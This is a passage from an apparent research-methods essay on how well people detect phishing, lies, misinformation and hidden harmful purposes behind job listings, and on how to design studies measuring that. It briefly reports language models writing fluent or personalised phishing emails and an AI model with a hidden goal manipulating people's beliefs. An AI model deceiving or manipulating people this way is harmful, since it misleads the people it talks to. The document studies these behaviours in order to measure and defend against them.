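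Uneven feedback may explain part of the problem. Replies and later events often confirm that a genuine email was genuine, but someone who falls for phishing may not find out for months, if ever. The photographer's feedback is uneven in the same way.

### Emails compared with lies

Lies are harder to recognise than phishing. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* combined hundreds of experiments and found that people classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so when half the statements are lies, people believe 57% of what they hear. This tendency to believe is called *truth bias*, and in signal detection terms it is a strict criterion for suspecting a lie.

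Email studies don't all find a similar bias. In *Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019), 224 students and university staff rated 18 phishing and 18 genuine emails on a six-point scale. Where possible, the researchers matched the two sets by type of company and request, such as resetting a password. Participants recognised 67% of the phishing emails and wrongly suspected 31% of the genuine ones, so they showed almost no bias towards believing emails were genuine. Most participants mistook phishing emails with the logos of FedEx, Amazon and PayPal for genuine ones, and two badly formatted genuine emails for fraud.

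Jones and colleagues also gave some participants only five minutes for all 36 emails, or about eight seconds per email. Their average d′ was 1.00, compared with 1.19 for those who worked at their own pace and typically took 10 to 15 minutes. The AUC was 0.73 with the time limit and 0.76 without it. The researchers left out nine people who scored below 0.5, on the grounds that they had misunderstood the scale or used it badly. This probably makes both AUCs slightly too high, because someone with no ability would score below 0.5 about half the time by chance.

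The time limit had a modest effect. A worker who skims dozens of listings on a phone might lose a little sensitivity by rushing, but reading slowly would not make her a reliable detector.

### Phishing written with AI

A language model can write fluent phishing emails without the spelling mistakes that people learn to look for. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to write pairs of emails to employees of a fictional company. Each pair had one phishing and one genuine email with the same theme and a similar tone, and the researchers revised both by hand. Thirty people learned nine warning signs in a short training module and then judged the emails. The analysis covered 146 emails.

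Participants caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly suspected 11.2% of the genuine ones. The table compares these results with the others, using rates pooled over all participants. The last column shows how much an alarm multiplies the odds of harm.

| What people judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and truths (Bond and DePaulo) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
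| Kelly Harmon's emails (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis) | about 0.54 | about 0.20 | about 0.9 | about 0.4 | about 2.7 |
| Phishing and genuine emails, matched where possible (Jones and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| Paired emails written with AI (Winokur and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.11 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 6.7 |

The emails analysed for the last row contained strong clues, so the result does not show that AI makes phishing easier to spot. Winokur and colleagues chose how many warning signs to include, and before the analysis they removed 23 emails that were ambiguous or contradictory. Of the remaining emails, 73.9% of the phishing ones and 18.2% of the genuine ones came from an external sender. Someone who judged the emails only by whether the sender was external would have had a d′ of 1.55, not far below the participants' 1.88.

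Participants could have done much better. A computer model trained on the wording and warning signs of some of the emails classified the others with 96.5% accuracy. The model had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, and it may have picked up quirks in the emails' wording that would not appear in real phishing.

The most useful result for hidden purposes is that warning signs made people more suspicious of an email by about the same amount whether or not it was harmful. Winokur and colleagues counted how many of six signs each email contained, including links, urgent language and requests for personal information. Each additional sign multiplied the odds that people would correctly identify a phishing email by about 1.46, and the odds that they would wrongly suspect a genuine one by about 1.47. The signs therefore helped people tell the two apart only because phishing emails contained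 more of them.

Of the 17 themes, physical access and security is the closest to photographing a building's entrance. Participants recognised 41.7% of the phishing emails with that theme, the lowest share for any theme. But only two phishing emails had that theme, and differences between themes were not statistically significant overall.

Attackers can also use AI to tailor an email to its reader. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared personalised emails written by language models with ordinary phishing emails. Participants rated the personalised ones more realistic on average (4.17 against 3.77) and less suspicious. Among 35 of the AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal or came from a more credible sender aroused less suspicion. These are ratings of phishing emails, so they don't show how well people could tell them from genuine ones. They suggest that a burglar who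 mentioned the photographer's earlier work and used a plausible company name would worry her less.

### Does training teach people to see or to suspect?

Everyone in Canfield's and Winokur's experiments received some training, so the results can't show whether it helped. Companies commonly train staff by sending them fake phishing emails and teaching those who fall for one. According to the university's summary, Canfield suspected that such training makes people more cautious without always making them better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones.

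The best-documented dispute over whether training helps concerns online misinformation. In the browser game *Bad News*, players win followers by spreading misinformation with six manipulative techniques, such as impersonation and emotional language. Supporters call this method *inoculation*, on the theory that a small dose of manipulation works like a vaccine. Early studies reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game.

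Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used ROC curves to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games did not improve people's ability to tell them apart. Players rated all news as less reliable. The researchers call this more conservative responding because their model treats truth as the signal, but it is a laxer criterion for detecting fakes.

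*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, summarises 14 experiments with *Bad News*. For 11 of them, it gives the change in discrimination and the shift towards answering "fake" as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a change in standard deviations and is unrelated to d′. In one experiment with 1,216 people, discrimination improved by 0.02 and the shift towards "fake" was 0.37. In another, with 118 people, the shift was 1.40 among players and 0.55 in the control group, so part of the players' shift probably came from taking the same test twice.

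Comparing average ratings can hide this problem even when researchers include true headlines. Higham warns that the gap between the average ratings of two kinds of item depends on where people place their criteria. Suppose workers with a d′ of 1 rate the burglar's and delivery firm's listings from 1 ("definitely safe") to 4 ("definitely suspicious"). A crime-prevention course then makes them relax all three criteria by one standard deviation.

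| | Burglar's average | Delivery firm's average | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 2.07 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| After the course | 2.93 | 2.07 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The AUC shows that the workers are no better at telling the listings apart, even though the gap grows by about a quarter.

Training can also appear to work because the items in the second test are easier. One study of 1,002 people in India found a substantial improvement in discrimination after they played the game *Bad News* (Cohen's *d* = 0.45). Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias. Among those who saw the sets in the original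 order, only bias changed significantly.

Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general.

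Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the combined result of 33 experiments fairly persuasive but points out that they all came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically clear warning signs, adding more of them would not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent experiment in which people became more sceptical without discriminating better. The dispute is unresolved, but the contrary results make it unsafe to assume that a general lesson about manipulation will improve people's judgement of unfamiliar material.

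More specific training has a better record. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an exercise in which analysts studied 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36. Their c fell by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that the one-sided selection had biased them toward answering "AI". For someone who started with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, these changes would raise the hit rate from 69% to 79% and lower the false-alarm rate from 31% to 29%.

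Feedback may also help. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added practice with feedback to games such as *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues' table includes one of these experiments, with 2,558 people. Discrimination improved by 0.06 with the feedback exercises, a statistically significant but tiny gain, and did not improve with the game alone. The shift towards answering "fake" was also smaller with feedback (0.16) than without it (0.35).

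These results make sense if training raises sensitivity only when it teaches people a real difference they had been overlooking. AI-generated images often contain visual errors that an analyst can learn to find. In the photographer example, burglars asked for secrecy four times as often as delivery firms, so a lesson on secrecy could help a photographer who had been ignoring such requests. A lesson made up only of stories about burglars who hired photographers would more likely make her suspect everyone who wants pictures.

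### When more suspicion is worth having

Training that only makes people warier can still be useful. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, simulated the costs and benefits of reducing phishing risk, using estimates of people's sensitivity and bias from earlier research. The most vulnerable users, who were both less cautious and less able to recognise phishing, accounted for a large share of the total risk. In the simulation, changing people's bias had a greater net benefit than raising their sensitivity.

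A rough calculation from the estimated rates for Kelly Harmon's emails shows how this can happen. It compares a training course that relaxes people's criterion until c is 0 with one that raises d′ by 0.36, as the image training did, without changing c.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Course that makes people more suspicious | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Course that raises d′ by 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

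Suppose that 100 of 10,000 emails are phishing. People who take the course in suspicion would catch about 7 more of them than people who take the course in skill, but they would also raise about 1,630 more false alarms. The course in suspicion is the better choice if a miss costs more than about 230 times as much as a false alarm. That is plausible for a company, since a stolen password can be very expensive and a wrongly deleted newsletter usually isn't.

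On a marketplace where only 1 task in 1,000 is harmful, a miss would have to be about 2,300 times as bad as a false alarm for general suspicion to be worthwhile. False alarms also do more damage there than in email. If the photographer wrongly suspects a delivery firm, she may give up a week's pay, and the firm loses its pictures and perhaps its reputation. The case for general suspicion is therefore weaker for paid work than for email, unless the hidden harm is very serious or workers can easily act on a doubt, such as by asking the client a question.

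### From inboxes to job listings

Participants in these experiments had advantages that the photographer lacks. They knew that some of the messages were harmful and what kind of harm to look for, and about half of the messages were phishing. Fewer than one in a hundred ordinary emails is phishing, and Sawyer and Hancock's small experiment suggests that people may miss more attacks when attacks are that rare.

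Phishing emails also tend to contain stronger clues than a subtask has to. The most reliable clue in Kelly Harmon's inbox was the web address. A burglar who wants pictures of an entrance doesn't need a fake address or a stolen logo, and he can even use his real name. If people's suspicion depends on the number of warning signs, as it did in Winokur's experiment, a listing with no warning signs will seem safe whatever its purpose.

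Falling for phishing also usually harms the target or their employer, so phishing targets have more reason to be careful than the photographer, whose mistake would mostly hurt someone else.

She has some advantages over a person judging emails on a screen. She works for the client for a week, so she can ask questions, compare his answers and notice what else he wants. She also visits the building and might see that no van ever stops there. None of the email experiments let evidence build up over time, so they could underestimate how many workers would eventually become suspicious.

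If she has only the client's word about the job's purpose when she decides whether to accept it, lie detection may be a better comparison than phishing. With a d′ of 0.20, her suspicion would multiply the odds that the job served a burglar by about 1.2. If one such job in 1,000 served a burglar, a job she suspected would still have only about a 1 in 830 chance of doing so.

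## How should a study be designed so that its rates can be trusted?

A study must offer workers jobs that seem genuine and must not mention harm until the work is done, so that the workers aren't warned as people in the phishing experiments were.

Suppose researchers hire 600 people for one job each. They write 12 pairs of jobs, in which one version serves a harmful plan and the other a harmless one, and 25 people do each version. The harmful plans are fictional. For the photography pair, in which the harmful plan is a burglary, the researchers use a building whose owner has agreed to the study. The photographer still gets the listing, pay and messages that a burglar would send, so she has the same evidence to judge by as she would in a real case.

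In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend safe stand-ins of this kind for measuring how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. They warn that results on a stand-in may not carry over to the real task, and suggest first checking whether results on one stand-in predict results on similar ones. Using 12 different plans makes this check possible.

### Pairs that differ only in purpose

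The two versions of a job should differ only in ways that the purpose would cause. If the burglar paid $60 and the delivery firm $20, workers might react to the pay. But if the researchers edited the two listings until they were identical, workers would have no evidence of the purpose.

Hakim and colleagues made 84 of their safe emails by editing simulated phishing emails. They kept the length, topic, supposed sender and requested action, but corrected the grammar and toned down informal or aggressive language. This produces very close matches, but the editors decide how the two kinds of email differ. Workers who did well on job listings made this way might only be good at spotting bad grammar, which a burglar can easily avoid by using a language model.

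A better way to produce the job listings is to give some writers the burglar's goal and others the delivery firm's, without telling any of them what the study measures. The researchers set the pay, place, hours and approximate length, and the writers decide the rest, including how the client will answer likely questions. If the burglar's listings are vaguer, it is because their writers had something to hide. Some writers could be AI models, since an AI director may conceal a purpose differently than a person would.

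Recruitment can also distort the comparison. If the researchers posted both listings, wary workers might scroll past the burglar's, leaving mostly trusting people and making the hit rate too low. The researchers can instead recruit everyone through the same neutral advertisement for local errands, assign each person to a version at random, and only then send the details. People who decline at that point are still included in the results.

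### How hard is each job to see through?

A hit rate of 40% means little unless readers know how obvious the harmful jobs were. Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails have the same problem, because a low click rate may mean that the staff are careful or that the email was easy to recognise. To address this, Steves, Greene and Theofanos of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed in *A Phish Scale* that each email be rated before it is sent, using the number of clues it contains and how well its story fits the recipients' work. For example, a fake email about an unpaid invoice is much harder to recognise for someone who pays invoices all day.

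| Clues in the email | Story fits the reader's work well | Fits moderately | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

This is the preliminary version from 2019. It performed well when Steves and colleagues tried it on seven workplace exercises, but they wanted to test it on a wider variety of emails.

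For job listings, the clues could include requests for secrecy and refusals to explain. The fit would depend on the jobs a worker usually takes, so a request for photographs of an entrance would seem routine to a photographer but odd to a translator. People who don't know the study's results should do the rating.

The scale covers only phishing emails, but Winokur and colleagues found that warning signs raise suspicion of genuine emails too. Researchers should therefore rate both the harmful and the harmless version of a job and report the difference between the two ratings.

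Researchers can also check laboratory ratings of suspicion against behaviour. Hakim and colleagues took their simulated phishing emails from an earlier experiment, in which 158 people who weren't expecting phishing each received 21 of them, one a day. Students in the laboratory rated the emails that had drawn more clicks as less suspicious. Each email had gone to only about 40 people, so its click rate was imprecise, but the result suggests laboratory ratings can put messages in roughly the right order of difficulty.

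### Listen first, then ask

Asking the photographer whether she suspected her client may give her the idea. The researchers therefore collect her reactions in this order:

1. During the job, they record any questions, complaints, warnings to other workers or refusals.
2. After paying her, they ask her to list whatever thoughts she had about the job.
3. They ask what she thinks the job was for.
4. They ask how strongly she suspected a harmful purpose while she was working, on a four-point scale, and what she thinks the plan was.
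5. They ask whether she thought the job was part of a study.

Each question appears on its own page, and participants can't go back to change an answer. The first two steps collect unprompted reports. The third draws participants' attention to the purpose without suggesting that it is harmful, and the fourth collects a prompted report, with enough answer options to plot an ROC curve.

Research on lying shows that people mention honesty more often in their listed thoughts if they are asked about it first. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Clare and Levine in which people watched taped interviews and wrote down their thoughts. They mentioned honesty for 4.23% of the messages when they listed their thoughts first, and for 23.93% when they first answered a direct question about honesty. In a face-to-face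 version, the figures were under 1% and 8.46%.

Clare then showed 186 students a ten-minute job interview and measured their thoughts about honesty in two ways. Students who had not been told to look for lies listed an average of 0.57 thoughts about honesty, but they averaged 5.26 out of 7 on a questionnaire about how much they had considered the applicant's honesty. The questionnaire alone would suggest that most of them had been wondering whether she was lying. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.33).

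Some students believed that the applicant might join an advisory board whose decisions would affect them. They found the interview more relevant to their own lives than other students did, but listed barely more thoughts about honesty (0.81 against 0.72). A researcher therefore can't assume that workers will think about a client's motives just because a job matters to them.

Some evidence counts against the idea that questions create suspicion. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* describes two experiments in which researchers told some participants that they had used deception, then asked about suspicion. In the first, the admission did not increase the suspicion people reported, and in the second, their suspicions did not reflect what the researchers had admitted. But everyone still answered a question about suspicion. If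 that question was enough to tip them off, the admission might have added little. A study can avoid any such effect with almost no extra effort by asking participants for their thoughts before mentioning suspicion.

People may also hide what they know. In deception experiments, when an accomplice tells participants about the trick beforehand, many don't admit afterwards that they knew. Some worry about spoiling the study or losing their payment. People seem slightly more forthcoming when they answer on a computer than in an interview.

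In psychology, a *suspicion probe* is a question about whether participants saw through a deception. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, a 2023 article by Barrett, Neuberg and Luce, describes the problems with these probes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, the three researchers examined 1,130 studies in a leading journal. They found that 75% used deception but only 12% reported using a probe, and fewer than a third of those discussed how they scored the answers. Nobody has systematically tested whether the probes measure suspicion accurately.

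Researchers often use probes to decide whose data to discard. In a study of hidden purposes, that would discard the hits, the people who detected the harmful purpose. Excluding only those who suspected they were in an experiment could also remove hits, because someone may have recognised the burglary plan and concluded that nobody would really hire a stranger for it. With the fifth question, researchers can analyse the results with and without the people who suspected an experiment.

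### Is the suspicion right?

A worker who writes "scam?" has voiced a doubt, but she hasn't inferred a burglary. The researchers should settle their categories before they see any answers:

| What the photographer writes | How to score it |
|---|---|
| "I don't think he'll pay me" | A worry about pay, and no suspicion of a concealed purpose |
| "Scam?" | Suspicion, but no plan |
| "He's stalking someone who works there" | Suspicion of a harmful plan, but the wrong one |
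| "They want to know when it's quiet so they can break in" | The correct plan |

Two or more coders then score every answer without knowing which version of the job the person did. They compare each answer with the harmful plan from that pair and judge whether it matches. They score the delivery firm's workers the same way, since some of them will also guess burglary. If 10% of the burglar's workers name a break-in and 8% of the delivery firm's workers do, most of the correct guesses are probably luck. Coders can agree closely when the categories are clear. The three students who counted thoughts about honesty for Clare reached a reliability of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect.

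Radiologists face a similar problem when they look for tumours. On an ordinary ROC curve, a radiologist who calls a scan abnormal scores a hit if it contains a tumour, even if she was worried about a harmless shadow elsewhere. On a *localization ROC curve* (LROC), she scores a hit only if she also marks the right place. The vertical axis shows the share of abnormal scans that she calls abnormal and marks correctly, and the horizontal axis shows the usual false-alarm rate on normal scans.

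For job listings, naming the right plan replaces marking the right spot. In the earlier example, a hundred people rated the burglar's job and another hundred rated the delivery firm's. Suppose everyone also had to guess what harmful plan the job might serve, even if they thought the job was safe.

| What counts as an alarm | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Hit rate with the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
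| "Definitely suspicious" only | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Either "suspicious" answer | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Anything except "definitely safe" | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Every answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary curve always ends at 1, but the LROC curve ends at 0.35, because only 35 people named a break-in. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.71 under the ordinary curve and 0.30 under the LROC curve. The LROC area is the chance that a random person with the burglar's job both names the right plan and finds their job more suspicious than a random person with the delivery firm's job finds theirs, counting ties as half. Guessing blindly among ten equally likely plans would give an LROC area of 0.05.

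The comparison with radiology is imperfect because a tumour has a definite position, while a guess such as "casing the place" may or may not be close enough to count. Another problem is that a person who answers "burglary" every time would get full credit for the photography job. Using 12 different plans reduces this second problem, because no single guess fits them all.

Researchers can also ask what made people suspicious. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about manipulation by a chatbot. The researchers scripted where in the conversation the manipulation would occur, so they could compare those points with the ones people flagged. Similarly, the photographer could highlight the words in the listing that made her suspicious. If she highlights the payment terms, her doubt probably has nothing to do with burglary.

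### When each person does only one job

Each of the 600 workers gives one answer about one job, so nobody has an individual hit rate or false-alarm rate. A *probit model* can estimate d′ from everyone's answers together:

Φ⁻¹(P(alarm)) = −λ + d′·S

P(alarm) is the probability that a worker raises an alarm, and S is 1 for a harmful job and 0 for a harmless one. Φ⁻¹ is the function called z earlier, and λ is the criterion, which, like k, is measured from the harmless average.

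The equation gives the false-alarm rate, Φ(−λ), when S is 0 and the hit rate, Φ(d′ − λ), when S is 1. In the earlier example where 40% of people suspected the burglar and 20% the delivery firm, λ is 0.84 and d′ is still 0.59. Unlike the simple formula, the model gives margins of error and can include other influences, such as pay or whether the client is labelled as an AI agent.

A *mixed-effects* version allows for differences between people and between jobs. For person i and job pair j:

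Φ⁻¹(P(alarm)) = −(λ + aᵢ + bⱼ) + (d′ + uᵢ + vⱼ)·S

Here aᵢ is how much stricter than average the person is, and uᵢ is how much better than average she is at telling harmful jobs from harmless ones. For the pair of jobs, bⱼ is how innocent both versions look compared with other pairs, and vⱼ is how much easier than average they are to tell apart. The model assumes that each quantity follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates each curve's width.

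Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used a related model that allowed for differences in skill between participants, each of whom could attempt five tasks. With only one answer per person, the model can't separate differences in how strict photographers are from chance influences on their answers, such as finding a client charming. It can still estimate the differences between job pairs, because 50 people work on each pair.

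Pooling answers from people with different criteria makes d′ too low. If the standard deviation of people's criteria is σ, the pooled d′ is the typical person's d′ divided by √(1 + σ²). With a σ of 1, the pooled figure of 0.59 would correspond to about 0.83 for a typical worker. To estimate σ, the researchers could ask everyone to rate 20 more listings after the five questions, with the harmful and harmless versions mixed. But how much people differ in caution may change when they know that some listings are harmful, so the study should report the corrected d′ beside the uncorrected one.

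Another option is to give each worker several jobs from apparently unrelated clients and ask no questions until she has finished them all. Researchers can then see whether she complains or refuses on each job, but she may have forgotten what she thought about the first one by the time they ask.

### How many people, and how many jobs?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of dangerous capabilities should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because overlooking a real danger can be worse than a false warning. Applying that standard here, with the usual 5% significance level, gives these numbers:

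| Measure | Burglar's version | Delivery firm's version | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suspicion | 40% | 20% | about 135 |
| Complaints | 12% | 4% | about 300 |
| A rarer response, such as an unprompted mention of crime | 4% | 1% | about 700 |

A sample of 300 people per version is large enough for the first two measures but not the third. It is also too small to show that people can't detect hidden purposes. A difference that isn't statistically significant may reflect a small sample, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. If researchers treated a d′ below 0.2 as negligible and about 20% of workers suspected each version, an equivalence test would need about 1,300 people per version.

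The biology experiment by Hong and colleagues shows that a comparison can be inconclusive when the outcome is rare. In it, 77 novices had access to AI models and the internet, and 76 others had the internet alone. Four people with AI and five without it completed a set of laboratory tasks that model the steps for making a virus. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. A study in which four workers complained about the burglar and five about the delivery firm would be just as inconclusive.

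Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a particularly large number of harmless tasks. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance that none of the 300 people with harmless tasks would complain, so a study with no complaints can't rule out a rate of 1%. On a marketplace where one task in 1,000 is harmful and 12% of workers with harmful tasks complain, only about 1% of complaints would be right if the false-alarm rate were 1%, compared with all of them if it were zero. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 harmless tasks without a single complaint.

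Adding people doesn't make up for having too few jobs, because a study of a single plan mainly shows how well people detect that plan. Suppose d′ varies between job pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4. If all 600 people worked on the photography pair, the margin of error for d′ across jobs of this kind would be about ±0.8. If the same 600 people were spread over 12 pairs, it would be about ±0.3.

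### Control groups in studies of AI

AI experiments with human participants in 2026 vary widely in size. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had one group of 10 people and another of 47. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams. *AI Watchdog* had 30 people in each of five conditions, which would be too few to measure rare complaints.

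The largest of these studies, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About two-thirds talked to an AI model with a hidden goal, such as persuading them to support a policy. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments, so the researchers could measure how much more a conversation with the AI changed people's beliefs than reading the cards did.

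That control group suits a study of persuasion, but it couldn't provide a false-alarm rate for suspicion of the AI, because nobody in it talked to an AI that had no hidden goal. Experiments on harmful capabilities likewise compare people who have AI with people who don't. A study of hidden purposes has to keep the director and the kind of work the same and change only the purpose.

Deciding how to count people who drop out is harder here than in most experiments. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks, which makes sense when a study measures success. But a photographer who stops replying may have suspected a burglary or found better-paid work, so counting her as either an alarm or a non-alarm could be wrong. Researchers should calculate the rates once with dropouts as alarms and once with them as non-alarms.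 If many more people leave the burglar's version than the delivery firm's, the difference is evidence that they noticed something.

Researchers should also register their main measure, scoring rules and treatment of dropouts before they collect data. Otherwise, they could choose private suspicion, complaints or correct guesses as their main measure after seeing which gave the most striking result.

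### Deceiving people without wronging them

Workers can't give unprompted reactions if they know the study is about hidden crimes, though a study that announces its subject can still measure judgement. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes an experiment in which 749 people agreed in advance to judge whether news statements were true, so they were looking for falsehoods from the start.

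*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* explains that ethics codes allow deception only when other methods won't work. Researchers must also tell participants the truth afterwards (*debriefing*) and let them withdraw their data. Online participants who close the browser early miss both the debriefing and the chance to withdraw. This is especially serious in a study of suspicion, because the people who leave may be the ones who think they have been talking to a criminal. Researchers should send the explanation through the marketplace's messaging system to everyone who received a job, including those who declined it.

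*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to fake claims of AI assistance, is a reasonable model for consent. The researchers got approval from a university ethics committee and told participants about everything except the false claim. Afterwards, they explained the deception and gave participants another chance to withdraw. In the photography study, workers could agree to take part in research on online work, with some details withheld until the end. This would make the jobs somewhat less realistic, since people may trust a university more than an unknown client.

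A short debriefing message may not be enough. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) had 373 people watch a video and gave some of them false information about it. Some still believed it when interviewed about a week later, despite a debriefing. A photographer could likewise go on worrying that she had helped a burglar, or distrusting a delivery firm whose name the study had used. Researchers can avoid that distrust by inventing company names. To address the worry, they could copy Akbulut and colleagues, who used a video, a written explanation and a quiz that participants had to complete.

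Economists have long worried that deceived participants will distrust researchers and behave differently in later studies. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* reports two experiments with more than 2,000 crowd workers, in which misleading people about a study's purpose didn't change how honestly they reported coin tosses and dice rolls. This is somewhat reassuring, but learning that a client was only pretending to be a burglar may make a stronger impression than learning that a dice game had another purpose.

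The photography study also has risks that a questionnaire doesn't. A worker might call the police, confront someone at the building or lose sleep over what she has done. The researchers should tell the owner, the marketplace and the local police about the study in advance, watch the messages throughout, and stop the job and explain the study as soon as anyone seems distressed. They should avoid collecting pictures of passers-by. Every worker should get the full $60 in the end, even if she refuses the job or reports the client, but the researchers shouldn't promise this at the start because it would make refusing or reporting unrealistically easy.

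### What every report should state

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to define who counts as screened, enrolled, completed and analysed, and to share their instructions, scoring rules and AI prompts. Levine explains why studies of lying should not merge accuracy for truths and lies into one average, which depends on the mix of the two. A report on hidden purposes should state:

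- who the workers were, how the researchers recruited them, and how many received, declined, abandoned and finished each version
- what share of the jobs was harmful, and what the workers knew about that share
- the full text of both versions, how the researchers matched them, and how difficult they were to tell apart
- the exact questions in their original order, and which answers were unprompted
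- the number of hits and false alarms, as well as the rates and their margins of error, separately for private suspicion, complaints and refusals
- d′ and the criterion or the AUC, the model behind them, and the share of alarms that would be right at several realistic base rates
- how coders scored the guesses, how often they agreed, and how often workers with harmless jobs named the same plan
- whom the researchers excluded and why, including anyone who suspected a study
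- what the workers agreed to, how the debriefing worked, and how many withdrew their data
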